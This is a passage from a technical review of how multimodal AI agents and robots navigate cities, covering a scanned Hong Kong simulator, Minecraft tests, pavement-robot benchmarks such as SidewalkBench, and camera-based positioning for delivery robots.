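None of the recorded points was within 15 m of the goal, so GPT-5.5 didn't fail by walking past its destination or stopping a moment too late. Some runs ended because it stopped too early, but most of its closest approaches were probably well short of the goal.

GPT-5.5 responded differently to obstacles in two of its long runs. In the first, a hedge blocked the direct route. The agent noticed a ramp, took it up to a footbridge, crossed a complicated road junction and continued towards the goal, but the run ended before it arrived. In the second, it tried to cross a road in what it took to be the direction of the goal. An obstacle in the middle of the road stopped it, and it kept trying to walk forward.

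The agent had a direction to follow in both runs. On the footbridge it left that direction for a while and returned to it later, but in the road it kept trying to go straight toward the goal as if there were a path. Zeng and colleagues saw agents without memory make a similar mistake on a street graph, when they kept trying to go forward at a dead end. The agents in Hong Kong have a record of their earlier actions, so GPT-5.5 could have noticed that it was repeating itself. Each failed attempt used up one of its 150 actions.

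A detour is also hard to judge while it is happening, because an agent on the right ramp may be moving away from its goal, just like one that has taken a wrong turn. To tell the difference, the agent has to remember why it chose the ramp and recognise where the ramp leads. An overhead map may not show where the ramp leads, because a footbridge and the road beneath it occupy the same place.

### Closed roads and moving people

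In one set of tasks, a road closes after the agent has set off. A notice lists the closed sections, the map marks them, and the agent fails immediately if it crosses one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 each completed one of the 30 tasks, and the other ten models completed none.

Agents almost never completed long routes even on open roads, so these success rates can't show how much the closure itself matters. The share of runs in which the agent respected the closure is more informative. It ranged from 10% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro to 46.7% for Claude Opus 5, so even the best model crossed a closed section in more than half of its runs, despite the explicit warning. Agents spent over 93% of their time on the pedestrian network in these tasks, but this doesn't show that they adapted, because a closed path still counts as part of the network.

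Compliance is not proof of good planning either. An agent that gets stuck before it reaches the closure also complies.

In another set of tasks, animated pedestrians walk along the network while the agent attempts a long route. Depending on the model, the agent collided with someone in 76% to 90% of runs. The controls probably contribute to this, because the agent can't react during a two-second move. If it and a pedestrian each walk toward the other at 1.4 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5.6 m in that time. Shorter moves would let the agent look more often, but at half a second per move, its 150 actions would allow only 75 seconds of walking.

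The researchers don't report how often human testers bumped into people under the same controls, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the model's judgement. The pedestrians had no measurable effect on arrivals, which were already rare. The 12 models arrived in eight of 960 attempts with pedestrians and 12 of 960 without.

### A compass and a planner in an artificial city

*SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems with older models in computer-generated cities. A simulated robot dog had to follow two to four instructions in a row, covering about 500 m in total. Each instruction came with a picture of what the robot should see after completing it. The robot also had a compass and images showing the distance to surrounding objects.

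Without extra training, the best model, o3-pro, completed 8.3% of routes with no obstacles or traffic, and an average of 46% of the instructions on each route. In a harder version with obstacles, pedestrians and cars, the best of three models completed 2.1% of routes. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit people or vehicles an average of 4.3 times per run, and GPT-4o did so 10.4 times. Gemini also broke traffic-light rules more often than the other models, largely because it detected red lights only after entering the junction and then stopped there.

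Junctions were difficult even without traffic. When models failed to walk to a junction as instructed, they had misjudged its distance in 53% of cases and not noticed it in another 28%. Tests on a street graph do not reveal either problem. VELMA's code, for example, reported each junction to the language model.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o make only the larger decisions, leaving the detailed movement to a conventional path planner. The agent then covered an average of 27% of the distance to the goal, up from 16%, but it still completed no routes, so steering was evidently not GPT-4o's only problem.

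### Newer models in Minecraft

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results in the Hong Kong model for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence on recent models comes from the video game Minecraft. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 30 player-built copies of real places, such as parts of Cape Town, Tokyo and Zürich. The agent walks freely, but walls and slopes can block it. It has to visit up to 12 places in a given order and come within 3.5 blocks of each (a block represents one metre). As in the Hong Kong model, it can consult a map that shows its position and destinations but no route.

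GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks. The table gives results for the 125 outdoor tasks and for long routes in Hong Kong where researchers tested the same model.

| Model | Minecraft, outdoors (%) | Hong Kong, long routes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.4 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra's Minecraft score shows that an agent built on a current model can walk long distances without a street graph and find its way around obstacles. It doesn't show how the model would do in Hong Kong. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both did far better in Minecraft than in Hong Kong, so the Minecraft test must be easier in some important ways.

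One likely reason is that agents in Minecraft act by writing short programs, so a single decision can contain many moves and turns. In a copy of New York's Plaza Hotel, GPT-6 Astra worked out how to climb one turn of a staircase, then repeated the same moves in a loop to climb three more. Agents also get up to 500 decisions and six hours. Their programs can query the state of the game, apparently including their exact coordinates. When a destination is within 32 blocks, a marker appears in the agent's view, which makes the last part of the route much easier. There are no pedestrians or vehicles to avoid.

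In the Minecraft test, the stronger models were much better at recovering from mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that runs of ten or more decisions within one block of the same spot made up 2.7% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions and 51.7% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Gemini often kept checking the map, opening menus and processing screenshots without moving on. In a copy of the White House, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash entered through the same doorway and found the way ahead blocked. GPT-6 Astra went back, took another doorway and reached the right bedroom in 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek recognised that the passage was blocked but kept revisiting the nearby rooms for 143 minutes, until it reached its decision limit.

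When GPT-5.5 got stuck in the road, it lacked this ability to give up on a blocked route. Newer models would therefore probably do better in Hong Kong than the 12 in the original test, but there is no good basis for predicting by how much.

### Why scores are higher on street graphs

AgentNav reached 94% of its goals in New York with GPT-5, an older model than any of the 12 in the Hong Kong tests. The New York and Hong Kong tests differ in many ways.

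| | AgentNav in New York | Long routes in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Along edges that always lead to the next node | Free, but subject to collisions |
| One action | Walk to the next junction | Walk for up to two seconds, turn or use the map |
| View | A street photograph of each exit, with a compass label | One camera view of a scanned surface |
| Position | The model's own estimate, plus a record of visited junctions | A marker on the map |
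| Destination | A famous place, given by name | A place marked on the map |
| Arrival | Crossing the boundary of the destination | Coming within 15 m of a point |

The New York and Hong Kong agents can each take 150 actions. Junctions on the New York routes are about 40 m apart, so 150 moves cover roughly 6 km. But an agent walking at an ordinary pace in Hong Kong covers at most 420 m, so one long detour may use up all its actions.

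The images may also matter, because aerial photographs probably capture shop fronts less sharply than a street-level camera does. The high recognition scores suggest that the images are clear enough for many purposes, but the recognition questions may favour things that are easy to see.

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from free movement. Cao and colleagues tested one part of the problem by painting the route on the ground in Minecraft as a green trail with arrows. This should have removed most of the difficulty of finding a walkable path, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell by 2.8 points, which could be chance, and GLM-5.3-Flash's did not change. Both are among the weaker models, and stronger ones might make better use of the trail.

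In the Hong Kong tests, agents almost never completed a long route even with one marker for their own position and another for the goal, so a position marker is not enough. The results don't show whether knowing one's position matters, because the researchers did not run the same routes without the marker. Even if they had, success rates were so low that removing it could hardly have made a visible difference. The comparison by Watanabe and colleagues had the same problem on map routes.

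In Minecraft, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 6.1 points and GLM-5.3-Flash gained 4.0 when the screen constantly showed their position and heading. But the researchers also added a local map and made the destination markers visible from any distance, so the gains may have little to do with position. They are also small enough to be due to chance.

The Hong Kong model would allow a cleaner test because its pedestrian network is already a graph. Researchers could run the same 80 long routes with agents that move from junction to junction, with and without the position marker. If agents arrived much more often, most of the difficulty would be in walking between junctions. If they still failed, the difficulty would be in choosing the route, and comparing runs with and without the marker would show whether agents could use their position to choose it.

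## Machines on real pavements

Researchers and companies have also sent robots along real pavements. Unlike the agents in the previous sections, these robots usually steer with small neural networks, and they get their route from a map or only have to reach something nearby. Multimodal models have played a larger part in trials where robots follow written instructions, but most of those trials were indoors. No published trial seems to show a multimodal model crossing a real city by sight alone.

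### Learning from videos of people walking

In *CityWalker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a steering network on 2,000 hours of YouTube videos filmed by people walking through cities. The videos show what a walker sees, but a robot also needs to learn how the walker moved. The researchers used visual odometry, which estimates the camera's movement by comparing successive frames. The network receives five recent frames, their positions and a target position, and learns to predict the walker's next five positions. The rest of the video supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them by hand.

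Small errors in visual odometry add up over a long walk and make the reconstructed path unreliable, so the researchers use only short stretches. Visual odometry also can't determine scale from a single camera, because a slow walk past small, nearby objects can look the same as a fast one past large, distant objects. The researchers therefore express each movement as a multiple of the average step in that video. If the network predicts a movement of 1.2 steps and the robot's step is 0.5 m, the robot moves 0.6 m.

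CityWalker's goals are coordinates. A tool such as Google Maps divides the route into waypoints, and the network takes the robot from one to the next. An iPhone supplies the robot's position, the real-world equivalent of a position marker. The robot doesn't have to recognise landmarks or choose a route, but the researchers note that large errors in the phone's positioning can disrupt it.

After fine-tuning the network on six hours of recordings from a remote-controlled robot dog, the researchers tested it on the same robot in unfamiliar places. The goal was generally 50 to 100 m away, and the network had to signal arrival within 5 m of it. It succeeded in 77.3% of runs, compared with 57.1% for the best competing method. It completed every run that went straight ahead, but only 62.5% of those with a left turn and 66.7% with a right turn. The researchers report 8 to 14 runs of each kind, but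 no combination of run counts in that range produces these percentages. The percentages would fit 17 successes in 22 runs, in which case the true success rate could be from about 57% to 90%.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o's steering on recorded data instead of a live robot. By the fifth predicted step, its direction was off by an average of 72°, compared with 8° for CityWalker. Random directions would be off by 90° on average. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may steer better.

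In *UrbanNav*, Mei, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the target coordinates with descriptions of landmarks. They cut 3,553 hours of walking videos into two-minute clips and estimated the camera's path in each. A robot's camera usually faces forward, so they discarded clips in which the walker looked too far up, down or to the side. They also removed clips with sustained crowds, which left 1,566 hours. Removing the crowded clips keeps risky manoeuvres out of the training data, but the network therefore learns little about crowded pavements.

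A large multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then identified fixed landmarks near the walker's path, such as buildings, signs and traffic lights. People removed unclear ones, and the model described each remaining landmark in about 17 words on average. This produced 3 million examples, each combining an instruction, a landmark and a path.

On the robot, a smaller network replaces Qwen. It receives the instruction, the current image and eight earlier ones, and predicts the robot's next eight positions relative to its current one, as well as whether the robot has arrived. The network isn't given coordinates for the goal, so the robot has to find the landmark in its camera view.

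UrbanNav succeeded in 83.3% of its real-world runs, which fits 20 successes in 24 runs. The same network without the web videos succeeded in a third of runs. UrbanNav reached every landmark that was in view at the start and came with a clear instruction. When the landmark was hidden or out of view, it succeeded in 62.5% of runs, probably five of eight. Mei and colleagues do not report how long the routes were, but they describe the network as designed for local navigation rather than long searches.

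High success rates over short distances say little about crossing a city. Suppose CityWalker's runs averaged 75 m, and that its chance of failure was the same on every such stretch. A 2 km route contains about 27 of these stretches, so the robot would complete it without help only

$$0.773^{27} \approx 0.1\%$$

of the time.

### Written instructions on a real robot

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* includes tests of two systems that use multimodal models. The researchers put both on a wheeled robot and gave each the same 100 tasks in ten places, including laboratories, cafés, libraries and homes. The only outdoor place was a garden.

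The JanusVLN system uses a single forward-facing camera and chooses small movements directly, such as turning 15° or moving 25 cm. CLASH uses a 360° camera and chooses waypoints, and a laser scanner helps the robot map its surroundings, track its position on that map and drive to the waypoint. This gives CLASH something close to the dead reckoning that simulators provide automatically, but it must calculate this from its own sensor data.

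| Result | JanusVLN (%) | CLASH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 61 | 66 |
| Success on the robot | 22 | 51 |
| Came within range of the goal at some point | 27 | 67 |
| Stopped nearby and where the instruction specified | 17 | 37 |
| Hit an obstacle | 51 | 7 |

Both systems did worse on the robot than in simulation, but the robot's tasks also included harder instructions. Twenty expressed a need, such as being tired and wanting a bed, and ten required the robot to retrace its steps. CLASH completed seven of the need-based tasks and none of the retracing tasks. Subtracting these from its total leaves 44 of the 70 ordinary step-by-step tasks, or 63%, close to its 66% in simulation. The same calculation gives JanusVLN 15 of 70, or 21%, far below its simulated score.

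The simulated routes differed from the real ones, so these comparisons are rough. Still, how well performance transfers from simulation to the real world seems to depend heavily on the system. CLASH's wider view and laser scanner probably explain much of its advantage, because JanusVLN collided with something in about half its runs, and each collision ended the run. However, the trials can't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the model.

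Stopping was difficult here, as it was for agents that followed directions in Street View. CLASH came within range of the goal in 67 runs but ended there in only 51. In 14 of those 51, it stopped close enough to count as a success but not where the instruction specified, for example before going through a door instead of after.

### People, ramps and kerbs

*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine steering networks, including CityWalker, against the hazards of a pavement. The tests took place in simulation, but some of the researchers work at Coco Robotics, which operates delivery robots, and several of the networks learned from recordings of remote-controlled robots on real pavements. In each test, the robot had to reach a goal 10 to 20 m away without hitting anything or leaving the permitted path.

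| What the robot encounters | Average success of nine networks (%) | Best network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No people | 38.5 | 81.8 |
| One person standing in the way | 32.3 | 83.0 |
| People in conversation | 17.2 | 48.2 |
| A queue | 12.3 | 35.0 |
| Someone walking towards it | 17.4 | 43.8 |
| Someone approaching from the side | 19.8 | 65.2 |
| Someone overtaking it | 43.2 | 95.2 |
| People on a pedestrian crossing | 3.8 | 13.6 |
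| Someone signalling it to stop | 1.7 | 11.6 |

At pedestrian crossings, the robot has to find the ramp in the kerb, stay on the crossing and avoid people coming from different directions. Even OpenPilot, which did best with no people around, never succeeded at these crossings.

OpenPilot is the smallest of the nine networks, with 8 million parameters, but it learned from 1,000 hours of pavement recordings. InternVLA-N1, which has 7 billion parameters and includes a multimodal model, succeeded in only 20% of tests with no people present and never stopped correctly for a person who signalled to it. Relevant training data seems to matter more for steering than general knowledge or size.

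CityWalker succeeded in 2% of SidewalkBench's simulated tests with no people in them, although it had reached 77.3% of its goals on real streets. One possible reason is that a robot fails in SidewalkBench if it leaves the pavement, whereas the real trials counted timeouts and interventions to prevent collisions as failures. CityWalker may also have had trouble with the artificial images. So a low score in simulation does not always mean that a robot will fail outdoors.

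On longer simulated routes, OpenPilot had 0.68 failures per 100 m, the lowest rate of the nine. A failure meant that the robot collided with something, left the path or got stuck, and the simulator then put it back on course. At this rate, a 2 km food delivery would require 13.6 human interventions, or about one every two minutes at OpenPilot's average speed of 1.19 m/s.

The researchers also directly compared simulation with the real world on a small scale. They gave another network, FlowPilot, extra training on simulated pedestrians. Its success at crossings rose from 13.6% to 69% in simulation and from 0% to 40% in reality. Its success at stop signals rose from 0% to 49% in simulation and to 50% in reality. Simulated practice can evidently help on real pavements, but the trials were too small to show how reliably.

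### Finding a position by camera

A delivery robot also needs to know where it is, and GPS can be unreliable between tall buildings. A GPS receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. If the signal bounces off a façade and travels an extra 30 m, the calculated distance is 30 m too long, which can shift the calculated position. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, said that the company's GPS and existing systems might fail in dense areas with high-rises (Gioino, 2026, *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots*).

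Robots can use cameras to correct such errors. In visual place recognition, a computer compares the current view with a database of images whose locations it knows. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, or vector, and learns to give similar vectors to images of the same place even when the light or angle differs. The computer looks for the stored vector $d$ most similar to the vector $q$ of the current view, often by their cosine similarity:

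$$\frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

The robot may check the best-matching stored images in more detail, for example by comparing the arrangement of windows and signs. The matching image gives the robot an approximate position. If the stored images are 10 m apart along a street, the nearest one may be up to 5 m from the robot.

Visual positioning can be more precise. The map stores the three-dimensional positions of many small visual features, such as the corners of a window frame. Once the software has matched enough of them to the camera image, it uses where they appear in the image to calculate the camera's position and orientation, including tilt.

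The mapping company Niantic Spatial, which split off from the developer of the game Pokémon Go, offers a system of this kind, trained partly on scans that players chose to submit. In March 2026, the company announced that it would deploy the system on Coco's delivery robots to help them navigate between tall buildings and reach pick-up points accurately (Niantic Spatial, 2026). Gioino put the fleet at about 1,000 robots in cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki. Coco has since expanded to Britain. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) reports that it planned to start in Canary Wharf, a London district full of office towers. Its robots were on London's streets by November, according to *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026).

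Niantic Spatial describes its positioning as accurate to centimetres, compared with 3 to 5 m for GPS in good conditions. Hayden (2026) explains in *Ground Truth* that this precision is possible only where someone has already scanned the place. In unscanned places, the system corrects GPS errors by combining camera images with other data. According to Niantic Spatial's technical documentation, the resulting position is still "coarse", and the system needs a GPS reading to start from. The first correction may take a minute or longer in some regions.

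Even in scanned places, a robot's estimated latitude and longitude are only as accurate as the map's alignment. If the map is rotated by 1°, a point 100 m from its centre is about 1.7 m out of place. This error matters when the robot gets a door's latitude and longitude from another source, but not when it uses the map itself to find the door.

The centimetre figure describes the product in general and was not measured on Coco's robots. The partnership announcement gives no accuracy figure, and Rash told Gioino in March that the work with Niantic was "very early". The deployment is therefore good evidence that a company considers camera positioning useful, but weak evidence of its accuracy in daily deliveries.

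The camera does much the same job as GPS by matching the view to a stored map. No language model has to reason about a tower or a shop sign, so visual positioning is also not evidence that multimodal models can find their way by landmarks. The stored map is why it can be so much more precise than the photo geolocation described earlier, in which a model had to place a street view from its general knowledge. A multimodal agent could use visual positioning too, but that would give it only the equivalent of a position marker, and agents in Akihabara and Hong Kong often failed even with one.

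### From Street View to the street

No published experiment seems to have tested the same multimodal agent in Street View and then on the streets it depicts. The robot-dog trial of Mem4Nav tested such an agent outdoors, but on only one hand-designed route. A person with a phone could make a useful first comparison without a robot, by walking the routes, sending the agent a picture of each exit at every junction and going wherever it chose. This would test the agent on current images without requiring it to avoid people or traffic. For now, the evidence on each difference between Street View and the street is mostly indirect.

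Street View images can be years old, and shops may have closed or scaffolding may have covered a sign since they were taken. This particularly affects agents that rely on what a model learned from the web, because the model's knowledge may match the old photographs better than the present street. Tests in Street View would then overstate how well an agent would do outdoors. The tests by Borate and colleagues in an indoor arena suggested that changes in appearance can hurt a model's accuracy. UrbanNav succeeded in 91.7% of runs by day and 75% at night, but this is probably a difference of only two runs. Neither result shows how much old street photographs inflate an agent's success rate.

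Agents in Street View often receive a clear image of every exit, labelled with its direction, whereas a robot's camera may be close to the ground, shaking or behind a parked van. In the survey's trials, the real images had more motion blur and lens flare than the simulated ones. But a robot can move slightly to see around an obstacle, while an agent in Street View has to go to another node because each panorama has a fixed viewpoint.

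On a street graph, every available move succeeds. A real robot has to find ramps, stay on the pavement and notice when something blocks its way. CLASH's few collisions involved steps too low for its laser scanner to detect. A graph can also allow moves that a pedestrian should not make. Many Street View images come from cars, so an agent that follows them may travel down the middle of a road and go straight through a junction without looking for a crossing. OpenPilot's failure rate gives some idea of the difficulty a graph leaves out, although it also comes from simulation.

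The cars and people in Street View do not move. At a real crossing, a robot has to wait for a safe moment and then avoid other people, which the networks in SidewalkBench almost never managed. Moving people can also make it harder for a robot to find its way. The survey describes robots that changed course unpredictably when something temporarily blocked their view of an object near the goal.

A wrong turn in Street View usually adds only a few moves, but on a real street the extra distance takes time and exposes a robot to more hazards. By the earlier estimate for AgentNav, GPT-5 would use about 22 decisions making and undoing wrong turns on an average New York route. At about 40 m each, these add nearly 900 m, or more than ten minutes of walking. At OpenPilot's failure rate, a robot would need about six more human interventions over that distance. A run that counts as a success in the simulator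 could therefore be a poor delivery.

A simulator pauses while the model computes its next move. PReP takes 12 seconds per move, which would be fast enough for choosing streets. But a robot moving at 1.19 m/s covers 14 m in that time, so it could not rely on the same model to avoid a pedestrian. CityWalker processed 1.7 images per second on a laptop, or one every 0.7 m at that speed. A smaller image encoder raised the rate to 20 per second. A slow model can still be useful if it makes only the larger decisions. In the survey's trials, CLASH took longer over each decision than JanusVLN but spent less time on inference overall, because it chose waypoints instead of small movements. But its large model ran on a remote server, and the researchers found that network delays could slow the robot considerably.
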